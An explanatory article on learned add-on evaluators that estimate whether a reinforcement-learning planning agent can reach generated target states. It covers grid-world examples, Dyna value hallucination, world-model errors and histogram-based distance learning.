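# Learned add-on evaluators that reject an agent's infeasible plans

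## Planning agents and add-on evaluators

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses its actions partly by predicting their possible outcomes. Many such agents contain a learned model that generates situations for the agent to aim for, and the agent pursues the most promising ones. These models sometimes mistakenly generate situations the agent cannot reach. An add-on evaluator is a second learned model, added alongside the agent, that estimates how likely the agent is to reach each situation. The agent can then discard those it is unlikely to reach.

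Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest account of the design in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. They took the idea from a psychiatric explanation of delusions, in which one brain system forms beliefs and another rejects the false ones. Their agents use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

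### An agent on a grid

Picture a floor of twenty-five squares, five by five. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the top-right corner, and the agent moves one square at a time: up, down, left or right. A few squares hold lava, and stepping on lava ends the attempt. The shortest safe route takes eight moves. (Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on grids of this sort, mostly twelve squares by twelve, with the lava in random places.)

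The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the agent's square and the positions of the lava and the goal. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from the current state. It may involve chance, such as going right nine times in ten and up otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, from the first move until the agent reaches the goal or the lava.

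After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*. On this floor it is 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. A slow success gets the same reward as a quick one, so the reward alone gives the agent no reason to hurry. Zhao (2025) makes this point about a very similar navigation task in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The usual remedy is a *discount*, a factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal on the eighth move is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, at the start, while reaching it by a twelve-move detour is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31.

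The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. The starting square has a value of 0.48 for an agent that always takes the shortest safe route, and a much lower value for one that wanders and often ends up in the lava. Value therefore depends on both the state and the policy, as does feasibility.

### Proposals, and when the agent uses them

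The agent's *generator* does the imagining. Some generators take a square and a move and predict the next square. Others suggest a distant square as a subgoal, such as the one in the middle of the floor. A *proposal* is anything the generator offers the planner, and a *target* is a proposal that specifies a state, or a set of states, to reach.

Each target has an *attainment test*, a function h that returns 1 if a state satisfies the target and 0 otherwise. For the target "the centre square", h returns 1 only when the agent stands there. A looser h could also accept the four squares around the centre, so that the target covers five states. Zhao and colleagues tried both single-state and multi-state targets.

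Agents use proposals at two different times. In *decision-time planning*, the agent plans to choose its next move. From the corner, for example, it compares a few candidate squares and heads for the one that seems to lead to the goal soonest. MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games, searches a tree of futures that its learned model predicts before each move. In *background planning*, the agent uses imagined experience to train its value estimates between moves. The classic example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991. Its model generates imagined moves from squares the agent has visited, and the agent learns from these alongside real ones. When it acts, it uses the estimates it already has.

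Background planning needs little computation when the agent acts, but it cannot adapt on the spot to a floor the agent has never seen. Which style does better seems to depend on whether the methods are classical or modern. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two for tasks that call for fast responses. Decision-time planning did worse in the classical versions but as well or better in the modern ones, both when the agent learns and plans on one task and when it must transfer what it learned to another. An evaluator meant for general use therefore has to serve both styles. A bad proposal sends a decision-time agent towards a place it cannot reach, and it puts a false number into a background agent's value estimates.

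### Learning from stored experience

Three pieces of machinery from ordinary reinforcement learning matter for the evaluator too.

The first is the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. Each entry typically records one transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The agent learns from random batches of these entries, often long after they were recorded, so it can learn many times from a single walk across the floor.

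*Bootstrapping* means updating one estimate towards another estimate instead of towards a final outcome. The simplest rule of this kind is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where s is the present state, s′ the next one, r the reward in between and α the size of the correction. Suppose the agent has already learned that the square beside the goal is worth 1, and still has an estimate of 0 for the square before it. It steps from the second square to the first. With α = 0.5 the estimate rises from 0 to 0.45, and after another such step to 0.675, on its way to the correct 0.9. The agent did not have to finish the episode to learn this. The price is that an error in one estimate spreads to its neighbours by the same route.

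*Off-policy learning* is learning about one policy from data that a different policy produced. Early on, the agent may have wandered the floor almost at random, but it can still use those transitions to estimate how well a more purposeful policy would do, because they show where each move leads. Almost anything in a replay buffer is off-policy to some degree, since the policy has usually changed since the agent stored it. When a neural network replaces the table of squares, combining off-policy learning with bootstrapping can make estimates diverge, including those of an evaluator that learns in the same way.

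### What the evaluator reads and returns

The quantity the evaluator estimates is *feasibility*: the probability that the agent, following its policy from its present state, reaches the target within a given number of steps. In symbols, let D be the number of steps until h first returns 1. Feasibility within τ steps is then

p(D ≤ τ) = p(D = 1) + p(D = 2) + … + p(D = τ).

Suppose the agent on the grid is a little erratic. When it aims for the centre square, it arrives on its fourth move 50% of the time, arrives on its sixth move 30% of the time, and ends in the lava the other 20%. The feasibility of the centre square is then 0 within three steps, 0.5 within four or five, and 0.8 within six or more. A steadier agent on the same grid would have a higher feasibility for the same square. Feasibility therefore depends on the agent's policy, except for targets that no policy can reach, such as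 a square the generator has invented in a nonexistent sixth column.

The evaluator reads the agent's transitions (where it was, what it did, where that led, and whether the episode ended) and the generator's proposals, including those the agent never pursues. It doesn't need the task's reward, because its learning rule counts steps. It returns a score for each pair of present state and proposal. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, a small three-layer neural network produces the score as a sixteen-bin histogram over arrival times. Adding up the first few bins gives the feasibility within that many steps.

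The evaluator does not change the agent's weights, architecture or training loss. When the team attached it to DreamerV2, an agent that learns inside its own model of a video game, they gave the evaluator its own optimizer. Keeping the two separate has a practical reason, because Zhao writes that when a model and the rest of an agent share one network for representing states, their training signals often compete, and tuning the balance between them does not always help.

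### Three requirements

Zhao and colleagues set three conditions for an evaluator of this kind, and the conditions explain most of the design.

The evaluator has to learn without hand labels. On a five-by-five floor, a person could label all 625 pairs of starting and target squares, and a computer that knows the floor's rules can calculate the correct answers exactly. The team calculated them for its own small grids, but only to measure the evaluator's errors. An agent that sees the world through a camera has no such list, and no list could include every state a generator might invent. The labels come instead from the attainment test h, which checks whether the target has been attained each time the agent enters a state. This works as long as someone can supply h. On a grid, h is a trivial comparison. For DreamerV2, the team had to construct h from a statistical distance between internal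 states and a check that the agent's predictions of reward, discount and value also matched. Preliminary trials suggested a separate tolerance for each part.

The evaluator also has to be minimally intrusive, because reinforcement-learning training is easily disrupted and a component that disturbs it can do more harm than good. The evaluator therefore learns by observing the agent, and it learns about the agent's own policy as that policy develops. In the main set of experiments, the agent and evaluator learned together over 1.5 million interactions, so the design does not require a *frozen policy*, one whose weights are no longer updated. Adding the evaluator does not require redesigning the agent's networks, but it does require changing the agent's code. For example, Skipper, one of the planners in those experiments, lays out candidate subgoals as a graph and searches it for a route. The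 team added two pruning steps to Skipper's planning code, one to remove duplicate candidates and one to remove candidates that the evaluator's estimates mark as out of reach.

The last condition is that one evaluator should serve all time horizons. Dyna requires an estimate of whether a predicted square is one move away, while Skipper requires an estimate of whether the agent can reach a subgoal at all, and roughly how soon. Separate evaluators for one, five and fifteen steps would each need their own training. The histogram holds the whole distribution of arrival times, so each planner can use it for the horizon it needs, and the team used a single simple implementation in all eight sets of experiments.

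### Watching and rejecting

Zhao and colleagues write that their evaluator learns "without the need to change the agent's behaviors or the architecture". This is accurate as a description of the learning. If the evaluator is attached to the grid agent but only logs its scores, the agent takes exactly the steps it would have taken without it.

The rejections change what the agent does or learns. When the evaluator rejects a decision-time planner's preferred target, Zhao and colleagues let the planner get another from the generator or explore more at random, so the grid agent takes a different route. In Dyna, the rejections affect learning. If the evaluator gives an imagined next square less than a 5% chance of being one move away, the program sets the error for that imagined move to zero, and the agent learns nothing from it. The formula for the training loss stays the same, but some of its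 terms are now zero, so the agent ends up with different weights even though the evaluator never modifies them directly.

When the evaluator rejects plans, the agent takes different routes, fills its replay buffer with different transitions, and may learn a different policy from them. Feasibility depends on the policy, so the evaluator's own rejections are part of the reason the quantity it estimates shifts. Freezing the policy would remove this source of drift.

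### Reachable, worth reaching, harmless

It is easy to hear "the evaluator approved this target" as "this target is a good idea". The evaluator's score means nothing of the kind. Whether a target is worth reaching is a question of value, and Zhao and colleagues define a target's worth as

(reward collected on the way) + (discount for the time taken) × (value of the state where the agent ends up).

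The agent stops pursuing a target when h returns 1 or the allotted τ steps run out. In the earlier example, the centre square is four moves from both the start and the goal. For a steady agent, there is no reward on the way to the centre, the discount is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and the value of the centre is 0.9³, or 0.729. Their product is 0.48, which matches the value of the whole journey, as it should. The top-left corner is just as feasible, but on a floor where it lies off the safe route, a detour through it is worth less. A feasibility evaluator does not measure this difference in value.

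Suppose a faulty one-step model predicts that the first move to the right will put the agent beside the goal. The planner multiplies that square's value, 1, by one step's discount and gets 0.9, nearly twice the value of the best feasible plan. The definition is sound because it uses the state where the agent actually ends up, but the planner used the predicted state instead. That substitution is justified only if the agent can feasibly reach the predicted state in the time allowed. The agent could reach the square beside the goal in seven moves, but the feasibility of reaching it in one step is zero, so the 0.9 is unreliable.

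Neither feasibility nor value determines whether a plan is safe. If the agent stands next to lava, an accurate evaluator will give the lava square a high score because the agent can reach it in one move, although the square's value is low. If a glass vase stands on the shortest route and the reward function doesn't account for it, the route over the vase is feasible and has the highest value of any route, even though taking it breaks the vase.

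Rejecting infeasible targets can still make an agent safer indirectly, for example by keeping it from crossing a lava field to reach a target that doesn't exist. But Zhao and colleagues point out that if the evaluator wrongly rejects a reachable target, the agent may turn to a riskier one.

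## Infeasible proposals and the harm they do

The faulty one-step model in the last example predicted a square that the agent could reach, though not in one move. Some proposals are worse than that, because no amount of extra time would help. Zhao and colleagues sort targets into three kinds, according to whether the agent could reach them with unlimited time:

- A *reachable* target is a state that some policy can reach from the agent's present state.
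- A *permanently infeasible* target is an imagined state that does not exist in the environment, so no policy can reach it from anywhere.
- A *temporarily infeasible* target is a real state that no policy can reach from the present one, though the agent could have reached it from a different one.

"Reachable" promises little, because a clumsy agent may never arrive at a state that a more skilful one would reach easily.

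### SwordShieldMonster

On the five-by-five floor, an agent that stays out of the lava can always walk back, so temporarily infeasible targets hardly arise. To study them, Zhao and colleagues built a grid called SwordShieldMonster. The agent must find a sword and a shield, both placed randomly among the lava, and then defeat a monster to earn the reward. Approaching the monster without both items ends the episode. A difficulty setting controls how dense the lava is, but a safe route always exists.

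The agent can never drop an item once it has picked it up. What it carries therefore divides the states into four classes, and some moves between the classes are one-way:

| The agent carries | Classes still open | Classes closed off |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four | none |
| the sword | sword only, both items | nothing, shield only |
| the shield | shield only, both items | nothing, sword only |
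| both items | both items | the other three |

Suppose an agent carrying both items receives a proposal that shows it empty-handed on a nearby square. The agent could have stood there empty-handed earlier in the episode, but it can't now. If the four classes are about equal in size, a generator that picked real states at random would never make this mistake while the agent carried nothing, but would make it three times in four once the agent carried both items. Similarly, an agent that starts an episode with the sword can never reach the states without it.

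Permanently infeasible proposals in SwordShieldMonster range from plausible to absurd. One shows the agent surrounded by lava, which looks like an ordinary scene at a glance. Another shows a grid with no agent.

The team also used an older and simpler grid, RandDistShift, in which the agent starts every episode with both items and only has to walk to the goal. This environment contains only states from the last row of the table, so no target is temporarily infeasible. Any remaining infeasible targets are states that don't exist. Running the same planners on both grids therefore helps separate the two problems.

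### Targets that cover several states

A target can mix all three kinds. Take the target "the centre square, whatever the agent is carrying", which covers four states, one for each class. For an agent that holds the sword, two of the four are closed off. Zhao and colleagues prove that the closed-off members make no difference to feasibility:

p(D(s, g) ≤ τ) = p(D(s, g⁻) ≤ τ)

Here g is the target, g⁻ is the same target with every infeasible state removed, and D is again the number of steps until the attainment test h first returns 1. Removing the infeasible states doesn't change D, because the agent never enters them and so they can never make h return 1. A target is therefore infeasible only if every state in it is infeasible. For this agent, "the centre square, without the sword" would be such a target.

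This matters in practice because many generators output a string of numbers without listing the states it represents. Such a target might include countless nonexistent states alongside a real one. By the theorem, the nonexistent states do not affect the target's feasibility, but they can affect its apparent value. A planner that judged the target by its most attractive state could overrate it, even if the evaluator judged its feasibility correctly.

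### Small error rates and long plans

In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the generator's candidate targets were permanently infeasible and about 5% were temporarily infeasible. These figures come from one generator on one kind of small grid, and they depend on how the generator is trained, as a later section explains.

The more subgoals a plan has, the more likely it is to contain an infeasible one. If each subgoal has an 8% chance of being infeasible and the errors are independent, about 22% of three-subgoal plans contain at least one infeasible subgoal (1 − 0.92³). The figure rises to 34% for five subgoals and 57% for ten.

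The 22% figure assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true. If a generator tends to make several errors in the same chain, fewer chains contain errors, but those chains contain more of them. The planner's search may affect the figure more. LEAP, one of the planners that Zhao and colleagues tested, searches for the shortest chain of subgoals that leads to the goal. It generates many chains, keeps the best-scoring ones and generates new chains that resemble them. An impossible subgoal can make a chain look like a shortcut, in which case the search tends to keep it. The chains that LEAP finally chooses could then be infeasible more than 22% of the time, or less if its distance estimates happen to mark the impossible subgoals as far away.

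The same preference for high scores causes trouble for any decision-time planner. Suppose the agent carries both items and the safe route to the monster takes twenty moves. With a discount of 0.9, that plan is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. The generator proposes a state in which the agent stands in a gap in the lava, and a route through the gap would take eight moves. If the planner accepts the proposal, it values this plan at 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, more than three times as much. The agent sets off towards the gap, which will never appear because lava doesn't move during an episode. Depending on its policy, the agent may then wander along the edge until time runs out or step into the lava.

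In decision-time planning, underestimating a proposal does less harm than overestimating it, because the planner usually has a better option. Underestimated proposals can also do harm in background planning, because the agent learns from its imagined moves regardless of how good they look.

### Values from places that don't exist

Dyna, the background planner from the previous section, updates the value of a real state towards the value of an imagined next state. If the imagined state doesn't exist, the agent can never visit it to learn its value from experience. Its stored value then depends on how the program initialised it and how the network generalises from other states. Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Hallucinating Value* that this is a main reason Dyna fails with imperfect models. Their *Hallucinated Value Hypothesis* is that updating the values of real states towards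 the values of simulated ones impedes learning a good policy. They extend the point to real states that the agent rarely visits, whose values can be nearly as arbitrary.

They tested the hypothesis on a grid called BorderWorld, with a goal in the centre and a border of squares that the agent can't enter. The agent's model was perfect except that it was deliberately made to predict that a step into the border would succeed. The program initialised every value to 1, including those of the border squares.

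For example, suppose an agent is on a square next to the border, twenty moves from the goal. With a discount of 0.9, its best real action is worth about 0.14. The model predicts that a step into the border leads to a square whose stored value is still 1, so the imagined update pulls the value of that step towards 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. The agent now prefers that step. When it tries the step, it stays where it is, on a square whose best action seems to be worth 0.9, so the real update lowers the estimate only towards 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The next imagined update raises it again. Real experience can't correct the error as long as the border square keeps its false value.

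Jafferjee and colleagues ran five agents on a 42-by-42 grid for 250,000 steps each and averaged the results over 30 runs. Three of the agents used common forms of Dyna that update the values of real states towards those of simulated states. These three collected a little reward early on and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, their value estimates were high along the border, even though the only reward was in the centre. The other two agents never made such updates and kept learning.

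The damage can take a while to show. Jafferjee's master's thesis, *Chasing Hallucinated Value* (2020), describes one Dyna agent that briefly learned faster than plain Q-learning, which uses only real experience. The agent's values still looked fairly accurate at 20,000 steps, but it stopped improving at around 25,000 because false values had spread inward from the border.

### Imagining backwards

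One of the two successful agents used a new algorithm, *multistep predecessor Dyna*, which Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues later made the focus of a revised version of the paper, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. Its model works backwards from a state the agent has visited, predicting which state and action could have come before, then what could have come before that, and so on. The agent updates the value of the predicted earlier state towards the rewards along the path plus the value of the real state at the end.

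If the imagined earlier state doesn't exist, changing its value does little harm because the agent will never reach it. A neural network may spread some of that change to real states, but Jafferjee and colleagues argue that this does much less harm than updating a real state towards a false value.

The "multistep" part is necessary because a backward model that updates one step at a time can imagine a path from a real square into the border and back onto the grid. The last update on that path moves a real square's value towards a border square's value, which brings back the original problem. The other successful agent avoided this by imagining only one step back, which is safe but spreads information slowly.

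The team designed BorderWorld to expose the problem, so they also tested the agents on three standard tasks, with random initial values and a model learned from 100,000 recorded transitions. In Catcher, where the agent catches falling fruit, and Puddleworld, a navigation task, all three common Dyna variants did worse than Q-learning, so their simulated experience did more harm than good. Multistep predecessor Dyna did better than all of them. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, two of the three common variants beat Q-learning despite the suspect updates. The one-step backward agent did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, although it never updated a real state towards a simulated one. The hypothesis therefore seems to identify a serious risk, but how much harm it does depends on the task, and avoiding it doesn't guarantee good performance.

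An agent that keeps updating its model as it acts can correct some of these errors but not others. A false high value draws the agent to the border, where it collects data that can teach the model that the wall is solid. But a false low value keeps the agent away, so it never collects the data that would correct the error. When Jafferjee and colleagues kept updating the model every 32 steps, the gaps between the algorithms narrowed in Cartpole, but multistep predecessor Dyna still performed best in the other two tasks.

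For an add-on evaluator, the most relevant experiment would leave Dyna unchanged and discard only the bad updates. Zhao and colleagues credit *Hallucinating Value* (2020) with such a test, in which an *oracle*, a program with access to the right answers, rejected updates that relied on imagined states. The current version of the paper contains no oracle test. It compares update rules that differ both in how fast they spread information and in whether they rely on imagined states. The comparison supports the diagnosis but doesn't measure how much rejection alone would help. Later results with a learned evaluator provide more direct evidence on that question.

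Imagining backwards also has limits as a general remedy. Several states may lead to the same one, so the backward model often has no single right answer. And a decision-time planner must imagine forwards, because it has to predict where its actions will lead.

### Where the errors come from

Some invented states come from training a model to minimise the average squared error of its predictions, as Jafferjee did. This pushes the model towards the average of the possible outcomes. If an agent passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the best prediction by that measure puts the agent inside the pillar. Others come from overgeneralising. In almost every square of BorderWorld, moving west lowers the agent's horizontal position by one, and a neural network is likely to extend that rule to the squares beside the wall.

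Much larger models still make such errors. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. Their dataset holds 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation and Atari games, and they kept ten tasks out of training. They measured how far the model's predictions drift from what the simulator does, rather than counting impossible states, as a computer can on a small grid.

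The model failed in three ways. In the first, it misread the scene before predicting anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it sometimes placed the agent and goal correctly but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. In the second, it largely ignored the action and produced a plausible video of what usually happens next. In the third, an impossible event occurred partway through a long prediction, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

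These failures only partly match the three kinds of target. The wrong maze is a permanently infeasible state. A prediction that ignores the action may show a state that is reachable, but not through that action. The Pong ball may also appear in a position it could reach, but much sooner than the rules allow. For a planner, the last two failures resemble that of the faulty one-step model, which got the timing wrong.

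Hansen and Wang trace all three failures to sparse training data. Errors concentrate in situations that the training set rarely covers, especially near the limits of the data. Their dataset covered tasks unevenly, with the 20 largest supplying 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest 0.7%. They could also detect likely errors without labels or further training, using three signals. The first is how much a predicted scene changes when it is turned into an image and encoded again, since a badly formed scene tends to change in the process. The second is how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of its computation, and the third is how much it varies when the model starts from different random noise. All three signals tracked prediction error on 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks.

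The same signals can guide data collection. The model imagines several courses of action, and the agent carries out the one where the signals predict the most error and records what really happens. Hansen and Wang adapted the model to tasks it had never seen with as few as 50 real trajectories collected this way. They also reduced errors by sampling every task equally often during training, regardless of how many frames it had.

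Scarce training data is a convincing explanation for targets that don't exist as states, but it explains temporarily infeasible targets less well. In SwordShieldMonster, the training data may contain thousands of scenes in which the agent carries nothing, and a generator can reproduce one of them perfectly. Encoding the image again would reveal no fault, because the image has none. The error is proposing that scene to an agent that already holds the sword, so a checker must consider the current state and the target together to detect it.

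## Learning how far away a proposed state is

Zhao and colleagues train the evaluator to assign a probability to each possible value of D(s, g), the number of steps the agent takes to get from state s to target g. The probability that the agent can reach the target within τ steps, P(D ≤ τ), is then the sum of the first τ probabilities.

An average number of steps would be simpler to learn, but it loses information the planner needs. The erratic agent from the first section arrives in four moves half the time and in six moves 30% of the time, and otherwise ends up in lava. Its average is infinite because it sometimes never arrives. Counting "never" as 16 steps brings the average down to 7. A steady agent that always arrives on its seventh move has the same average, but its feasibility within five steps is 0, compared with 0.5 for the erratic agent.

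In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) built an agent that plans routes through its own stored observations. They learned distances by giving a reward of −1 per step, which makes the value of an unreachable goal minus infinity. An ordinary network can't output that value, and they found networks with clipped values hard to train, so they instead predicted a distribution over distances whose last entry means "at least this many steps". Zhao and colleagues' evaluator has the same kind of output.

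### The update

The evaluator learns from one transition at a time. If the agent moves from s to s′, the distance from s should be one more than the distance from s′:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The rule needs fixed values at the places where the counting stops:

- D(s′, g) = 0 if s′ passes the attainment test, h(s′, g) = 1.
- D(s′, g) = ∞ if the episode ends at s′ and s′ fails the test.

Reaching the target takes precedence over the episode ending. If the target is itself a lava square, stepping on it ends the episode, but the remaining distance is 0 because the agent has reached the target.

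This is bootstrapping, as in the value update in the first section. It is ordinary value learning on a modified task in which every move earns a reward of 1, rewards are not discounted, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the target.

The rule also works on old transitions from the replay buffer, because the evaluator estimates the distance for a state and an action together. This distance is how long the agent would take to reach g if it took that action now and followed its policy afterwards. The stored transition supplies the action and its result, and the program draws the next action from the current policy instead of using the one the agent took at the time. The evaluator can therefore learn where an action leads even if the agent would no longer choose it. Averaging the estimates over the actions the current policy would choose in s gives D(s, g).

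### Sixteen bins

The output format comes from C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017 for learning the whole distribution of an agent's future reward. The name refers to its 51 bins. Here the bins stand for step counts from 1 to T, and T is 16 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The last bin covers everything from 16 steps to infinity.

With a histogram, "add one" means "move everything one bin to the right". If the histogram for s′ is (p₁, p₂, …, p_T), the update pulls the histogram for s towards

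(0, p₁, p₂, …, p_{T−2}, p_{T−1} + p_T).

The last two entries merge because probability can't move beyond the last bin. The update pulls the histogram for s towards having all the probability in bin 1 if s′ passes the attainment test, or in bin T if the episode ends without success.

Suppose three cells lie in a row and the third is the target. The agent's policy steps right with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. The evaluator is a table that starts with all the probability in bin 16. Each full update recalculates both histograms from the previous ones, giving weight 0.8 to the step right and 0.2 to staying.

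| Full updates | Middle cell | First cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bin 16: 1 | bin 16: 1 |
| 1 | bin 1: 0.8; bin 16: 0.2 | bin 16: 1 |
| 2 | bin 1: 0.8; bin 2: 0.16; bin 16: 0.04 | bin 2: 0.64; bin 16: 0.36 |
| 3 | bin 1: 0.8; bin 2: 0.16; bin 3: 0.032; bin 16: 0.008 | bin 2: 0.64; bin 3: 0.256; bin 16: 0.104 |

Direct calculation gives the same figures for the first cell. Arriving in two steps requires two consecutive moves to the right, so P(D = 2) = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Arriving in three requires the same two moves plus one pause, which can come before either move, so P(D = 3) = 2 × 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.256. Feasibility within three steps is P(D ≤ 3) = 0.64 + 0.256 = 0.896. The remaining 0.104 is still in bin 16 after three updates, and later updates spread it over bins 4, 5 and beyond.

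The same histogram can be used for every time limit below 16. For the first cell, feasibility is 0 within one step, 0.64 within two, 0.896 within three and about 0.973 within four.

*C-Learning* (2020) instead uses a network that takes the time limit as an input and returns the probability of reaching the goal within it. The policy also takes the limit as an input, so the agent can trade reliability for speed when time is short. A single histogram can't represent that choice because it describes only one policy. However, the histogram's probability of reaching the goal never falls as the limit rises, because a longer limit only adds bins. When the policy depends on the limit, that probability can fall, and *C-Learning* gives the example of a policy that avoids the goal when it has plenty of time.

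### A state that does not exist

Now suppose the third cell is replaced with a target that doesn't exist, such as a square in the sixth column of the five-by-five floor. Suppose also that the table starts out as wrong as possible, with every state's histogram putting all the probability in bin 1. Each full update moves the probability up one bin until it reaches bin 16 after 15 updates, and it stays there.

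In the corridor, every update added probability to bin 1 of the middle cell because the step right passed the attainment test. No state ever passes the test for the imaginary square in the sixth column, so nothing refills the low bins, and the evaluator doesn't need a label marking the square as imaginary.

The evaluator learns to reject unreachable states for short time limits first. Its estimated probability of reaching such a state within τ steps falls to zero after τ full updates, so the one-step estimate used by Dyna takes one update and a 15-step estimate takes 15. Updates in real training are smaller. If each one moves only half of the probability in each bin, the probability that began in bin 1 needs 30 updates to move an average of 15 bins. Lava speeds this up because an episode that ends without success moves probability directly to the last bin.

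Temporarily infeasible targets need no special rule either. For example, a target might show the SwordShieldMonster agent without its sword. Once the agent holds the sword, every move leads to another state where it still holds it, and none of these states passes the test, so their probability shifts toward the higher bins. If the agent hasn't yet found the sword, the same target can keep much of its probability in the low bins.

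All this assumes that the evaluator stores its estimates in a table and trains on the infeasible target, which depends on the choice of training pairs. A neural network adjusts its estimates for many states at once, and its errors can be harmful if they make a distance look too short. Eysenbach and colleagues called such an error a "wormhole", because the planner searches for short paths and will route the agent through the false shortcut. They trained several networks on the same data and combined their predicted distances, which they found crucial for planning with images. Whether they used the largest prediction or the average made little difference. Their agent planned only through observations it had made, so bad distances can harm even a planner that never generates new states.

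### Training the network

To train a network on histograms, the program needs a measure of how far the predicted histogram q is from the one the update calls for, q*. C51 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ q*ₜ log(q*ₜ / qₜ), summed over the bins t.

If the agent has just reached the target, q* assigns all its probability to bin 1. A network that gives bin 1 a probability of 0.25 then has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to zero at 1. Because the network predicts probabilities for bins instead of a number of steps, large distances don't dominate small ones in training. Zhao counts this as a main advantage of C51 for agents that learn several quantities at once.

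A simpler way to train a histogram can give the wrong feasibility. It takes the average of the next state's histogram, calculates the new average, and trains toward a histogram concentrated on the one or two bins nearest the new average, instead of shifting the whole histogram. Zhao writes that the agents in the thesis used this variant by default.

Suppose a state s always leads to s′, and from s′ the agent has an even chance of arriving in two more steps or never arriving. The full shift gives s a probability of 0.5 in bin 3 and 0.5 in bin 16. The simpler variant averages 2 and 16 to get 9, adds one, and puts all the probability in bin 10. It therefore gives a feasibility of 0 instead of 0.5 within five steps, and 1 instead of 0.5 within twelve steps. If an evaluator's bins are meant to represent probabilities, it needs the full shift, at least where arrival is uncertain. The two methods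 agree when the moves and the policy are deterministic. They also agree about one-step feasibility, since only the attainment test can put probability in bin 1.

Zhao and colleagues measured their evaluator's accuracy on the grids by comparing its average distance with the true one. That comparison would hardly separate the two histograms in the example above, which have averages of 9.5 and 10. The comparison is good evidence that the evaluator can distinguish near targets from far or impossible ones, but weaker evidence that each bin holds the right probability.

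### From steps to discounts

A planner such as Skipper also needs the discount for the time a subgoal will take. The histogram already contains it. The program keeps the probabilities and changes the label on each bin from t to γᵗ, so the expected discount is

E[γᴰ] = p₁γ + p₂γ² + p₃γ³ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first two terms for the first cell of the corridor are 0.64 × 0.81 and 0.256 × 0.729, and the full sum is about 0.771.

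Discounting the average distance would give a different answer from averaging the discounts. The difference is tiny in the corridor, where the average distance is 2.5 steps and 0.9²·⁵ is about 0.768. It is large for the erratic agent on the grid, whose expected discount is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.3 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.487. That agent's average distance is infinite, which would give a discount of 0.

The evaluator could learn the discount directly, but Zhao found this numerically difficult when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounts for 1 to 16 steps lie between 0.99 and 0.85, so the network has to distinguish nearly equal numbers. Step counts are evenly spaced, and a program can convert them to discounts afterwards.

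If the last bin keeps the label γ¹⁶ in this conversion, a target that doesn't exist gets a discount of 0.185 with γ = 0.9, or 0.85 with γ = 0.99. It should get 0, which would remove it from Skipper's plans. The program can label the last bin 0, which also treats distant targets as impossible, or discard distant targets before calculating anything. Skipper drops links longer than a threshold, which Zhao set at eight steps after plotting how often the agent failed to reach targets at various true distances. Failures were close to zero at short distances and rose steeply beyond nine steps.

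Zhao and colleagues also give a version for an agent that abandons its target after τ steps. Every bin beyond τ gets the label γ^τ, because the agent stops trying at that point. For the corridor with τ = 3, this gives 0.64 × 0.81 + 0.36 × 0.729, or about 0.781. This figure multiplies the value of the state where the agent ends up, which may not be the target. Multiplying the target's own value by it would repeat the mistake of the faulty one-step model.

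### Far away or never

On an empty twelve-by-twelve grid, opposite corners are 22 moves apart. For a competent agent in one corner, the evaluator puts nearly all the probability in bin 16 when the target is in the opposite corner, and also when the target doesn't exist. Its histogram can't distinguish the two cases and only supports time limits up to 15 steps.

How much an evaluator needs to distinguish distant targets from unreachable ones depends on the planner. A planner that uses subgoals only a few steps apart doesn't need the distinction, because it would skip both. Eysenbach and colleagues' agent ignored links above a maximum distance and still reached goals more than 100 steps away by chaining short links. A planner that judges a distant target with a single estimate needs more bins. But with 100 bins, a nonexistent target's probability takes 99 full updates to reach the last bin,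 instead of 15.

Bins can also widen with distance. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) uses one bin for a distance of 1, the next for 2 to 5, and wider ones after that, with the fifth covering roughly 21 to 50 steps. Unequal bins don't suit the shifting update, because one more step should move some of the probability out of the 21-to-50 bin, but the histogram doesn't record how much. The method avoids this problem by counting the steps between pairs of states on stored trajectories and training a network to predict the right bin. Counting requires a recorded trajectory between the two states, so it never produces a training example for a state that doesn't exist.

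### Building the attainment test

Every finite distance the evaluator learns depends on h having returned 1 at some point. If h is too strict, it can miss arrivals, and reachable targets end up in the last bin with imaginary ones. If h is too loose, it counts nearby states as arrivals, and the evaluator can judge invented targets reachable. For example, if h accepts any square within one move of the target, an agent in the fifth column counts as having reached the adjacent square in an imaginary sixth column. The evaluator would correctly call that target feasible under this definition, but the plan might still depend on the agent occupying the imaginary square.

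Zhao and colleagues tried this looser test on both of their grids, using data from random walks. They recalculated the true distances under the new definition, and the evaluator's estimates converged towards them. The method can therefore handle a broad target, but someone still has to decide how broad to make it.

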